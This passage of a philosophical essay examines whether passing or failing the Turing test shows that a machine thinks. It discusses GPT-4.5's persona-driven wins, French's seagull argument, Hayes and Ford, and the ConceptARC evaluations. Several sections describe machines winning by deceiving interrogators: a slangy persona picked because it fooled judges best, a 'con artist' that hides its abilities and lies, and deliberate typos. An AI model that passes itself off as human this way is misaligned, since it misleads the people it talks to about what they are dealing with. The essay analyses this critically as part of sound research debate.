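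The study also compared programs that write captions. GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but BLIP's captions passed for human more often. Zhang and colleagues do not present their tests as a measure of intelligence, and this result is a reason to agree with them.

### What counts as a valid run?

The New Zealand team also object to the character the machine plays. One persona Jones and Bergen used in 2024 was a young person who writes briefly, uses slang and makes spelling mistakes. The team point out that it strongly resembles Eugene Goostman, whose character gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. A terse teenager who doesn't take the game seriously likewise has an excuse for saying little.

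This objection is weaker when the interrogator has to choose between a machine and a human. An interrogator who excuses a dull reply from the machine must still judge the human's replies less human to choose the machine. But the human players weren't told to adopt a character that suited the game, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had role-played an introverted 19-year-old. This would be easy to test by giving both players the same instructions.

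Gonçalves claims that Turing's test excludes any machine engineered specifically to pass it. If giving a model a persona counts as such engineering, GPT-4.5's pass is invalid, but he does not draw that conclusion. He writes that advances in language models now enable machines to pass, and he treats this as a scientific discovery that a program can master human language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. ELIZA's replies came from a script, whereas GPT-4.5 learned to converse from text and composed its replies during the game.

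Jones and Bergen similarly defend the persona, arguing that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that a language model without any would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being one. They add that further training could produce the same behaviour without a written instruction. These are good reasons not to disqualify the model, but they don't fully answer Gonçalves's worry. The researchers tried several characters and kept the one that fooled people best, so they did part of the work of deciding how to seem human. Bergen likewise says in UC San Diego's announcement that the models can pass for people but may be less good at working out how.

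Another criticism is that the runs, though valid, measured nothing about the machine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attributes the success of chatbots to the ELIZA effect, responds to such results by saying that the test measures human gullibility, not machine intelligence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* makes the same criticism, because the outcome depends on the observer's perceptions and the human player's language skills.

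ELIZA's results give some support to the idea that machines win because interrogators are gullible. It won 23 per cent of its five-minute games, and nobody thinks it understood anything. But gullibility, in the ordinary sense of believing too readily that there is a mind behind the words, does not explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate. An interrogator who believes everyone is human still has to pick one of two players, and would pick the machine only about half the time. Gullibility often doesn't explain ELIZA's wins either. Some interrogators chose it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

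The interrogators were mostly wrong because they had a mistaken or outdated idea of what machines sound like. Marcus is right that this is a fact about people, and that it can make a machine look better than it is. Jones and Bergen claim too much when they answer that a machine that beats the human in a direct comparison cannot have won by superficial tricks alone. If interrogators expect humans to use slang, a machine that uses slang has an advantage over a human who writes in full sentences, however little else it can do.

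### What the passes mean if passing is sufficient

The experiments show that ordinary interrogators can talk with a machine and a human for five or fifteen minutes and be unable to pick out the human. This exceeds Turing's forecast for the end of the twentieth century, although it came about 25 years late. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* concludes that the test, at least as first conceived, can now count as passed, but treats the result as only one piece of evidence about whether chatbots are intelligent.

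The experiments cannot show that whatever passes the test also thinks. Before any machine passed, people could say that passing is sufficient for thinking without having to apply that view to a real machine. Now they must either accept that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 think or explain why these games were not the test they had in mind.

Defenders of the Turing test are not necessarily making excuses when they discount a machine's success in a short, casual conversation. Dennett defended the test because an interrogator who can ask about anything can quickly probe a wide range of abilities. An interrogator who sends four messages about the weather and weekend plans does not use that freedom, so Dennett's argument gives little reason to conclude much from the machine's success. Shieber's calculation does not cover small talk either, and Turing expected a game with no questions barred to be far harder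 for a machine.

Anyone who defends the test this way should say in advance which game would count. Jones and Bergen suggest making theirs harder with games of an hour or more, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, payment for correct answers, and practice with feedback. Temtsin and colleagues propose 24 to 34 minutes, with 44 minutes as a practical substitute for no limit. The evidence on experts is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were better than other people at recognising AI answers, but in Jones and Bergen's games neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted success.

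Another view is that passing is only evidence of thought, in which case the number of games matters a great deal. ELIZA won nearly one game in four, so a single win is weak evidence. GPT-4.5 had a higher pass rate than ELIZA over about 250 games, which rules out luck but not a trick that works on most interrogators.

The newest model in these experiments, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones. GPT-4-Turbo's failure in particular does not show how a current model would do in the same setting under the same rules.

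### The same system passes and fails

The persona results bear more directly on whether passing is necessary for thinking. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games when told only to convince the interrogator that it was human, and among the students it did not do significantly better than ELIZA. It won 73 per cent when told to act as a slangy young introvert. If failing the test showed that a system does not think, GPT-4.5 would think under one set of instructions and not under the other, even though its training, knowledge and ability to reason were the same.

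The results also depend on who the interrogators are. With the plain instructions, LLaMa-3.1-405B won 47 per cent of its games with Prolific interrogators, who could not reliably tell it from a human, and 26 per cent with students, who could. The students may have done better because they shared a campus with the human player and could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. Not knowing where students in San Diego eat lunch is not evidence that a machine can't think.

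The failures under plain instructions may show that the model lacks part of what it takes to understand people. On Bergen's account, it can act human but cannot work out for itself what will seem human. But that ability is narrow, since it consists of guessing what strangers in 2025 expected a person and a chatbot to sound like. The human players often lacked it too. They lost 185 of 254 games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, and nobody would conclude from this that they were not thinking.

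Someone who wants to keep passing the test as a requirement for thinking could say that a thinker need only be *able* to pass under some set of instructions. GPT-4.5 meets that condition even when it loses. But a failure then shows only that one set of instructions did not work with one group of interrogators. GPT-4-Turbo lost 36 of 37 games in New Zealand with a single set of instructions, so we can't tell whether it would have lost with a different one.

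## Does failing show that a machine does not think?

If even one thinker would fail the Turing test, then passing it is not necessary for thinking. GPT-4.5, which passed or failed depending on the character it was playing, is already an awkward case for the claim that passing is necessary. Philosophers and computer scientists had long before described clearer cases, in which a thinker fails for reasons unrelated to how well it thinks.

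### Thinkers who would lose

A machine that refuses to lie would lose almost at once. The human player is trying to help the interrogator, so the question "Are you a machine?" is enough to tell the two apart, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that refuses to pretend on moral grounds. Losing for that reason does not show that the machine cannot think, and having moral grounds may well require thought. But a manufacturer can also program a machine to answer honestly, so the refusal is not evidence of thought either.

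Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, asks why anyone should connect intelligence with the ability to deceive. According to Pantsar, Turing chose imitation because experimenters can test for human-like behaviour, and he mainly wanted to keep people from overlooking intelligence in a machine that had it. Pantsar proposes putting an AI system into an existing group of people who interact regularly and are not running a test. The system passes if, after enough contact, the group cannot identify it as a computer. He also wants developers to build the system without this test in mind. His proposal removes the contest, but a machine that truthfully told a curious member of the group it was a computer would still fail.

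A thinker might also fail the test because its way of life differs from the interrogator's. French notes that the test tacitly assumes the players and interrogator share a culture, so a computer that said it spoke no English would give itself away immediately. Someone who spoke only Quechua would fail in the same way if they took the machine's place against an English speaker. Sharing a language may not be enough, because speakers also rely on unwritten conventions about what counts as an answer and what they can leave unsaid. Creatures who thought it rude to answer questions directly might soon seem inhuman to the interrogator, even if they were excellent physicists.

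Much smaller differences can have the same effect. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) cites an online discussion in which a programmer suggested testing players with a casual remark about "that September 11th thing", because a human would understand the reference. Another programmer replied that 70 per cent of the Earth's population would not.

Finally, a thinker might fail by being too fast or too accurate. Turing recognised this and had his machine make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Kabbach quotes Fostel's 1993 example of an alien robot that has absorbed all the Earth's libraries, media and daily conversations. The robot outdoes every human intellectually, and fails because no human is anything like it. Human players can lose in the same way. At the first Loebner Prize contest, judges repeatedly took a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

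Someone who thinks passing is necessary can answer that all these thinkers *could* pass. The honest machine could agree to pretend, the Quechua speaker could learn English, and the robot could hide most of what it knows. French's 1990 paper contains the best-known argument that some thinkers could not pass however hard they tried.

### French's seagulls and the rating games

French imagines a Nordic island whose people know of no flying animals except seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They reject moving through the air as a definition because a thrown pebble does that, staying aloft because clouds and balloons do, and having wings and feathers because penguins have both. They give up and adopt a Seagull Test modelled on Turing's. They track a real seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens, and may run any experiment they like. If they can never tell which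 is which, they certify that the machine flies.

Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. Perhaps only seagulls from that one island would pass. The philosophers accept this and assure inventors that failing "proves nothing", because they only want to be certain about the machines that pass. Their reasoning is sound, but their test is nearly useless for finding out what can fly. French thinks the Turing test is nearly useless for measuring intelligence for the same reason. He adds that intelligence comes in degrees, with sparrows below dogs and dogs below eight-year-old children, whereas the Turing test gives only a pass or a fail.

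The comparison holds only if a non-human thinker would be as easy to spot as a helicopter on the radar screen. French thinks it would be, because of what he calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on the unconscious network of associations among a person's concepts.

French's first example uses associative priming, in which seeing one word speeds up the recognition of a related one. People recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". The day before the test, the interrogator shows a sample of people words and non-words and records how long they take to recognise each. She then gives both hidden players the same task and identifies the human as the one whose times are closer to the sample's averages. To win, a machine would need to know how strongly people associate each concept with every other. He thinks it could learn this only by living as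 people do. Someone who has baked cakes, for instance, associates breaking eggs, setting the oven and taking out the cake in that order.

French also offers rating games, which look like ordinary conversation, for critics who might say that recognition times have nothing to do with intelligence. Players rate from 0 to 10 how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. The interrogator has already asked a sample of people fifty to a hundred such questions, and she again picks the player whose ratings are closer to their averages.

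French thinks "Flugblogs" would be a terrible name for a cereal because it brings to mind "flub", "thug", "ugly" and "blob". "Flugly" suits a teddy bear but not a glamorous film star, because it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". A machine cannot look these words up, because they are invented, and the interrogator can invent as many as she likes.

Another version uses only everyday words. Players rate pens as weapons, grand pianos as wheelbarrows, or dry leaves as hiding places. French would rate dry leaves about 4, because children hide in piles of them, although no definition of "dry leaves" includes this fact.

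French argues that banning such questions would not help, because questions about jokes, analogies and poetry depend on the same associations, and a test of intelligence has to include them. In Turing's own oral examination, for example, the interrogator asks whether "a winter's day" would do in a sonnet. Body shape would also affect the answers. A being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees would experience cycling, crawling and long trousers differently. French expects that its answers would expose it, though nobody thinks the position of the eyes matters to intelligence. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) repeats that an interrogator can detect physical differences between the players, which the typed messages are meant to hide.

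French concludes that the test guarantees only "culturally-oriented human intelligence". He thinks every intelligence needs some network of associations, but not necessarily a human one. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that whatever has human intelligence has intelligence, so passing is still sufficient. French agrees, but his argument concerns failure. If he is right, a machine that gives strange ratings to grand pianos has shown only that it has not lived a human life.

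### Would the rating games still expose a machine?

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that French's questions may be less decisive than he claims. Turing put the players in another room to conceal irrelevant differences, and the rules could also hide recognition times. Few interrogators would think of playing rating games. People also disagree about the answers. One of the entry's authors considers "Flugly" an entirely inappropriate name for a teddy bear because it resembles a rude word from college, and the entry asks whether the grand piano has wheels.

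In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney reported that a simple program could give human-like answers to French's questions by searching 350 million web pages for words that occur together. French replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed even on easy questions, because it did not account for how the words were related or the context in which they appeared. He added that a clever interrogator could identify a computer even if it answered many such questions well.

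Language models, which also learn from how people use words, have done much better. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, judges did little better than guessing at telling whether a word association came from a person or an AI system. The judges assessed single answers by impression, whereas French's interrogator compares many answers with averages from a sample of people, so a model might still fail his games. But the result counts against his claim that a machine without human experience would "invariably" fail.

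If language models can pass the test without having lived a human life, that does little to support the view that passing is necessary for thinking. They can pass because they learned from an enormous amount of text by people who had lived one. A thinker without that experience or that text would still fail.

### A harmful research goal

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford made the more practical complaint that aiming to pass the test was damaging AI research. They distinguished two versions of the game. In the "gender test", which they believed Turing intended, the judge tries to tell a woman from a player pretending to be one, without suspecting that the pretender is a machine. In the "species test", the usual version, the judge knows that one player is a machine and looks for signs of it.

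To win the species test, a machine has to persuade the judge that its human opponent is the machine. It must keep track of the impression it is making, hide any inhuman talents and lie when necessary. One winning program at the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford conclude that researchers pursuing this goal would be building "an artificial con artist". If so, even a machine that thought exactly like a person might lose, because people do not normally plan each sentence to sound human.

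Hayes and Ford also object that the test can detect only complete success. They write that a man who failed to seem feminine in 10 per cent of what he said would almost always lose the man-woman game. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this depends on how many questions he answers. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of exposing him, he will survive five answers 59 per cent of the time and twenty answers only 12 per cent of the time. Hayes and Ford are therefore wrong about short games, but failure in a long game is weaker evidence that a machine does not think, because longer questioning is more likely to expose a thinker that differs only slightly from people.

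Hayes and Ford argue that the goal of passing the Turing test ignores thinkers such as dogs. No dog would win an imitation game, but dogs clearly have cognitive abilities, and a machine with a dog's abilities might be useful in a car. They argue that the goal also led AI researchers to disown their successes. People called expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge in one field, "brittle" because they worked only in that field, though nobody criticises other machines for being specialised. Engineers put AI techniques into cameras and photocopiers, but rarely called the results intelligent. In 1994, a writer in *The Atlantic* called traditional AI "a backwater at best", partly because nobody had written a program that could converse convincingly on even one subject.

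Hayes and Ford compare this with the history of flight. Early inventors gave their machines beaks, feathers and flapping wings, and a textbook on aeroplane design still included flapping wings in 1911. Copying birds was sensible while nobody knew which of their features mattered, but progress came when engineers stopped imitating them and worked on separate problems such as lift, stability and control. The Wright brothers solved these one at a time, using box kites and launch catapults. Experimenters discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by working with artificial flyers, and only then could people recognise it in a gull's wing. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford write that "no aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight", since none can land on a branch.

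The comparison with flight is persuasive because anyone can see that an aeroplane flies without comparing it to a bird. There is no equally simple way to see that an unfamiliar machine thinks. Hayes and Ford's aeroplane example and French's helicopter example therefore make it plausible that a thinker need not resemble a human, but they do not help anyone recognise such a thinker.

The evidence that the test harmed research is weaker. It consists mainly of Hayes and Ford's observations, and by 2007 Legg and Hutter could find almost no research aimed at passing the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia agrees that imitating people should not define the field, but finds no sign that Turing thought it should, and sees no harm in keeping an artificial person as one distant goal among others. Some researchers still have a milder version of this worry. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement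 by the Cambridge AI centre CHIA, describes a recent article in *Science* which argues that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that its focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussions of artificial general intelligence.

Hayes and Ford also argue that the test cannot detect something characteristic of humanity, because in every game between two humans one must lose, so half the human population would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that losing is no evidence about a person's intelligence. That is correct, but then it is hard to see why losing should be much evidence about a machine's intelligence.

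### Too good to be normal

On Kabbach's reading, very able players lose because the Turing test is a test of *normal* human intelligence, the ordinary kind that most people have, so an exceptional performer fails it just as a poor one does. He cites Turing's reported remark at Bell Laboratories in 1943 that he wanted to build only a "mediocre brain", something like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. A joke made seven years before Turing's 1950 paper is weak evidence. The game itself is better evidence, since the machine has to be mistaken for whichever ordinary person is playing against it.

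Kabbach's main example is spelling. In one study of essays that native English speakers wrote for two standardised exams, only 10.7 per cent contained no spelling mistakes, so a player who never misspells a word stands out. In 1952 Turing allowed the machine to misspell words for this reason. Kabbach contrasts this kind of intelligence with "artificial smartness", the correct and exceptional performance that companies want from their products because few customers want a machine that makes mistakes. At first such a product performs too badly to seem normal. As the company improves it, it becomes good enough to seem normal, and then too good.

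Kabbach infers that models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass consistently, and cites a 2025 study by Restrepo Echavarría in which GPT-4 failed because it was "too smart". That inference has not held up well, since GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are more capable than GPT-4 and both won more than half their games. Kabbach accepts that developers could make the models pass, but expects this to require new training data full of normal human mistakes. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, written instructions to play a slangy young introvert were enough. Kabbach is right, though, that ignorance can look human, as it did to some interrogators in those games.

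Kabbach doesn't regard passing the Turing test as necessary for intelligence. He compares it with speaking English, which may show that someone has the human capacity for language, though millions of people with that capacity speak no English. His reading also means that we learn little from a verdict of "machine" unless we know the reason for it. A player who cannot follow a simple question and a player who answers a hard one instantly may both be judged machines, but only the first has given any evidence of lacking intelligence.

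### The charge of over-normativism

French, Hayes and Ford, and Kabbach all give reasons why likeness to an ordinary person is a poor measure of other kinds of thinker. Their arguments support a more general charge, that people have turned a human standard, useful as one sign of thought, into a norm that every thinker must meet. This charge can be labelled "over-normativism", though the label does not name an established position. Someone who makes it can still accept a pass as good evidence of thought, because the charge is only against treating a failure as proof that thought is absent.

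One reply to this charge is that Turing claimed at most that passing is sufficient. Copeland compares passing to breathing spontaneously, which shows that someone is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. In *Who's Afraid of the Turing Test* (1993), Jacquette likewise accuses French of turning Turing's sufficient condition into a necessary one. Jacquette is right about Turing but unfair to French, because the philosophers in French's example explicitly draw no conclusion from a failure. French objects that a test almost nothing can pass is useless.

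Jacquette has a better answer to that complaint. Rejecting the test because machines cannot pass it assumes that intelligent machines are possible. If they are not, a test that every machine fails gives the right results.

The reply that Turing claimed only that passing is sufficient for thinking does not defend Floridi and Chiriatti, who wrote that failing disqualifies a system from being intelligent. It also leaves a practical problem. If people accept only a pass as evidence of machine thought, they will never recognize a thinking machine that cannot pass, even if they all agree in theory that passing is not necessary.

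Another reply, suggested in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that any two intelligent agents who speak different languages should be able to hold some kind of conversation through suitable translators. This may be true, though nobody has tested it on other species, and it does not cover animals that have no language. Even if it is true, passing the Turing test takes much more than holding a conversation. A visitor from another planet, asked through a translator about its childhood, would describe a childhood on that planet. To make the visitor sound human, the translator would have to change the visitor's answers, and would then be doing much of the imitating. So translation supports something like Descartes's condition that a thinker must be able to use language sensibly, but not the condition that a thinker must seem human.

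### Could any general thinker learn to imitate?

A more promising reply is that an unfamiliar thinker would lose at first, but a *general* thinker can learn about unfamiliar things, including how people talk. Given enough time and information, it should be able to imitate them. If a machine makes a real attempt and still fails, that is some evidence that it is not a general thinker. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point against French. Children acquire their associations while learning a language, so it is unclear why a machine that can learn could not acquire them too.

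Turing's result that digital computers are universal is not enough to support this reply. One computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any other, but Turing adds that someone must programme it afresh for each machine it is to mimic. The result therefore implies at most that some program running on the thinker's hardware could play the game, not that the thinker itself could learn to, and a new program on the same computer might be a different thinker.

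Humans are general thinkers, but they imitate others with mixed success. In the New Zealand man-woman games, interrogators could not reliably tell the men from the women they were imitating. But when players in Zhang and colleagues' live game tried to sound like the machine, judges recognised them as human every time. They might have done better with more practice, though no amount of practice would let a person multiply large numbers as fast as a computer. So a general thinker can try to imitate a very different kind of mind and fail.

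A machine imitating a human has some advantages over a human imitating a machine. It can wait before answering or get a sum wrong on purpose, whereas a person can't speed up at will. If a machine learned that its speed or accuracy was giving it away and still kept losing for that reason, its failures would be a reason to doubt its general ability. Lack of experience is harder to fix. A language model can learn from a huge amount of human writing, but a thinker that had never met people or read anything by them might not know which of its answers were odd.

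Failing the test can be much stronger evidence against thinking when a machine has made a real attempt to pass, as an invented example shows. Suppose an observer thinks a machine has a 50 per cent chance of being able to think, and that without practice 20 per cent of thinking machines and 10 per cent of unthinking machines pass. A failure then lowers the probability that the machine thinks only to about 47 per cent. If practice raises the pass rate of thinking machines to 70 per cent and doesn't help unthinking ones, a failure after practice lowers the probability to 25 per cent. The reply is therefore right that such a failure counts for something, but how much depends on how many thinkers could learn to pass, which nobody knows for thinkers unlike ourselves.

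The reply also applies only to general thinkers. A dog cannot learn to imitate a person in typed conversation, and a machine might reason well about many subjects without ever learning to make small talk. Failure after a real attempt is mainly evidence that a machine lacks the ability to learn about people. It is evidence against thought only to the extent that thinking requires that ability.

None of the failures in the recent experiments followed such an attempt. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, had no chance during the New Zealand games to correct whatever revealed it as a machine.

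## Must machine thinking work like human thinking?

An interrogator in the Turing test sees only what the players type, so someone can admit that a machine gives excellent answers and still deny that it thinks, because it reaches them in the wrong way. Block's lookup table gives this objection some support, since a machine that only retrieves stored replies seems to do too little to count as thinking. Many critics go further and want the machine to reach its answers roughly as a person would, which applies a human standard to the process as well as the result.

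### Two ways to underrate a machine

Anthropocentric bias means judging a non-human system by human standards without good reason. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two forms of it that they think researchers have neglected. They understand why researchers worry more about anthropomorphic bias, the tendency to credit a machine with human traits on too little evidence, but they argue that anthropocentric bias does not correct it.

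Both forms involve a distinction psychologists draw between performance, which is how well someone does on a task, and competence, which is the capacity to do it under fair conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a competent student may fail because of nerves. Psychologists who study people draw conclusions about competence from both good and bad results. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models draw them only from bad results, which they take to show that the model lacks the competence.

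"Auxiliary oversight" is their name for overlooking an outside factor that hides an ability. Their example begins with a 2023 study in which Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave language models letter puzzles. For instance, if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves on two places. The models did as well as the average person or better. Martha Lewis and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell then used a shuffled alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also required counting positions in the shuffled alphabet, which language models could not do reliably without a tool such as a programming language. A person can look at the list and count along it.

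It is debatable whether counting is an outside factor here. Millière and Rathkopf treat counting and analogy as separate because someone can be good at analogies and bad at counting. But a solver who can move two places along the usual alphabet but not along a new one also seems to have missed part of the analogy. Defenders of a machine could explain away any failure by naming some obstacle, so such an explanation is credible only if the machine succeeds once the obstacle is removed.

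Andrew Lampinen made that check in another case that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Earlier studies had found that people handled grammar in sentences with several nested clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced.

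The other form is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine's method cannot be general if it differs substantially from the human one, even when the machine does as well as people. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition that differs somewhat from the one people use. The difference alone is no reason to say that the model cannot add, and it might even add better than people do. In the 2024 preprint of their article, they contrast it with a model that has memorised a giant table of sums. That model cannot add, because it cannot handle a sum missing from the table. On this view, a method has to work on new cases but need not resemble a human one.

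Their real-life example is less clear. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky deny that language models have genuine knowledge of syntax, although the models often agree with people about which sentences are grammatical. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers have found evidence of hierarchical syntax inside the models, even if the models compute it differently from how linguists' theories describe. This is a good reply to the linguists, but because it relies on the models having the sort of structure the linguists asked for, it doesn't show that a speaker could do without that structure.

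In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner identified a related bias in comparisons between humans and other animals, which he called "anthropofabulation". It combines definitions of mental abilities modelled on humans with an exaggerated idea of how good humans are at them. An animal or machine then has to match an ideal that most people would fail to meet. For example, someone who says that a machine doesn't understand a word because it cannot define it should first find out how many people can.

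### A test of human reasoning

In *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023) write that chatbots pass the Turing test but do not think. They propose testing instead whether a program reasons the way humans do, by treating it as a participant in psychology experiments.

The experimenters begin with inferences where people's judgments differ from formal logic. When told that it is cold or cloudy, people conclude that it is possibly cold. This does not follow in the standard logics of possibility, because the statement would be true if it were cloudy and could not be cold. People also reject some inferences that logic allows, such as the inference from "Possibly it is hot" to "Possibly it is hot or humid or both". Johnson-Laird and Ragni explain both results with the theory of mental models, which holds that people draw conclusions from models they build of the possibilities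 a statement describes. A program fails if its answers differ significantly from people's.

If the program's answers match, the experimenters ask it to explain them. They might ask whether "Ann is intelligent" implies "Ann is intelligent or rich, or both." A human-like program would answer no, because nothing suggests that Ann might be rich. Finally, the experimenters read the program's source code. The program passes if it has the same main components as programs that simulate human reasoning, including one system for quick intuitive inferences and another for slower deliberation, and fails if its principles are quite different.

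This test is harder to cheat on than a conversation. It checks whether a program departs from logic in the ways people do, and then whether a human-like mechanism produces those departures. Reading the code would expose a lookup table. The test is sensible for a psychologist who wants to know whether a program is a good model of the human mind, although it relies on one theory in a field where, as Johnson-Laird and Ragni say, the mechanisms are controversial.

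Johnson-Laird and Ragni's test is a poor way to tell whether something thinks. A program that followed logic perfectly would accept the inference about Ann and fail at the first stage, as would a student fresh from a logic course. The test penalises correct reasoning, much as Turing's game penalises correct arithmetic. Johnson-Laird and Ragni do not explain why a program that reasons differently from people is not thinking. Their test also gives little support to the claim that chatbots reason differently. They call its verdict on deep-learning programs, which include language models, "equivocal" until someone can explain how those programs reason. The article reports no experiment in which a language model failed the earlier stages.

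### Why an unfamiliar process might matter

Mitchell has a better reason to care how a machine works. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), she accepts that AI systems are highly skilled, citing their gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but she questions what anyone can infer from such successes. A person who does well at one kind of problem can usually manage similar ones, so an examination can assess many skills by testing a few. Examiners also assume that the candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet. A machine may do very well on the examination and then fail at a task that seems the same to a human. People call this uneven pattern "jagged intelligence".

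One of her examples is a school arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this to simple problems. Mitchell also describes a neural network that learned to classify skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one.

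*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026), which Mitchell co-wrote, found that children and adults easily transferred their skill at analogies to unfamiliar domains, while language models did not.

Mitchell's argument is about what we can trust machines to do. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and that researchers should study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. Someone can agree with this and still hold that an alien intelligence thinks. She worries about processes that break down on slightly different problems, and a process's being unlike the human one is at most a warning that it might break down in this way.

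In parts of her essay, she goes further and argues that training on language alone will not be enough for human intelligence, because people learn by acting in the world, have bodies and care about the consequences of what they do. These are differences in how people and language models learn, and we would need a further argument to show that they limit what a model can come to do. Mitchell seems to recognise this. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said she was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, though having one certainly makes learning more efficient. She also doubted that individual humans are very general thinkers, and attributed human generality more to living among other people.

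The failures in her essay come from systems built in 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may not repeat them. But her point about examinations holds as long as nobody knows which skills go together in a machine, whether or not any particular failure persists.

### Telling a missing ability from a different route

Millière and Rathkopf want to know whether a machine's method works on new cases, and so does Mitchell. Her 2026 review, *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines*, recommends not only counting a system's correct answers but also testing whether it can handle variations on a task and how it solves the task. So the disagreement is mostly about what to assume before testing a machine's method experimentally.

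In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested three AI models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models for the rule as well as the finished grid. They presented each puzzle either as an image or as text in which a number stood for each colour, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the puzzles as images.

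On the text version, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 per cent of the puzzles, and 75.6 per cent when it could also write and run computer code. People solved 73 per cent. Judged on the score alone, o3 was slightly better than people at abstract reasoning. But about 27 per cent of its correct answers in the version with code came with a rule that was wrong, or that fitted the examples without capturing the idea the puzzle was about. For people the figure was about 7 per cent. The table gives the models' results in per cent, all with code allowed:

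| Model | Solved as text | Correct text answers with an unintended or wrong rule | Solved as images | Intended rule stated for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

In one puzzle, the solver has to give the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found the colours that appeared least often, put their code numbers in order and chose the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but the numbers were arbitrary labels for colours. Suppose the row has three colours, and the middle one has the code 5 and the others 2 and 7. The rule correctly gives 5. If someone swaps codes 5 and 7, the rule still gives 5, which is now wrong, while a person looking for the middle colour would still get it right. Claude's rule was therefore a different way to reach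 only this one answer, and a solver who relied on it would lack the ability the puzzle was meant to test.

A rule can also differ from the human one and still be fully general. The models' rules referred to cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and less often to objects, but this could be only a difference in description. Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules incorrect, and some might still work if the puzzle changed. The 27 per cent therefore does not directly measure how often o3 would fail on an altered version. In preliminary experiments on two related sets of puzzles, the team found signs that models relied too heavily on the usual number codes, but they regard this evidence as only a start.

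The comparison with people has weaknesses too. People saw colours, which have no numerical order to notice, and nobody tested them on the numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. When members of the team classified the same rules independently, they agreed about 85 per cent of the time, so the categories are usable but not exact. A model may not have found its answer by using the rule it stated, although the grid matched the rule in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. Buckner's warning applies here as well, because the ConceptARC puzzles were meant to be easy for humans, yet people got more than a quarter of them wrong.

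With images, by contrast, the scores seem to understate the models' reasoning. All three models scored badly, but each gave the intended rule more often than it produced the right grid. They seem to have had trouble seeing the pictures, and often got the size of the grid wrong. Treating o3's 29.2 per cent as a measure of its reasoning would be a case of auxiliary oversight. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang et al., 2026) similarly traced about 80 per cent of models' failures on puzzles of this type to errors of perception.

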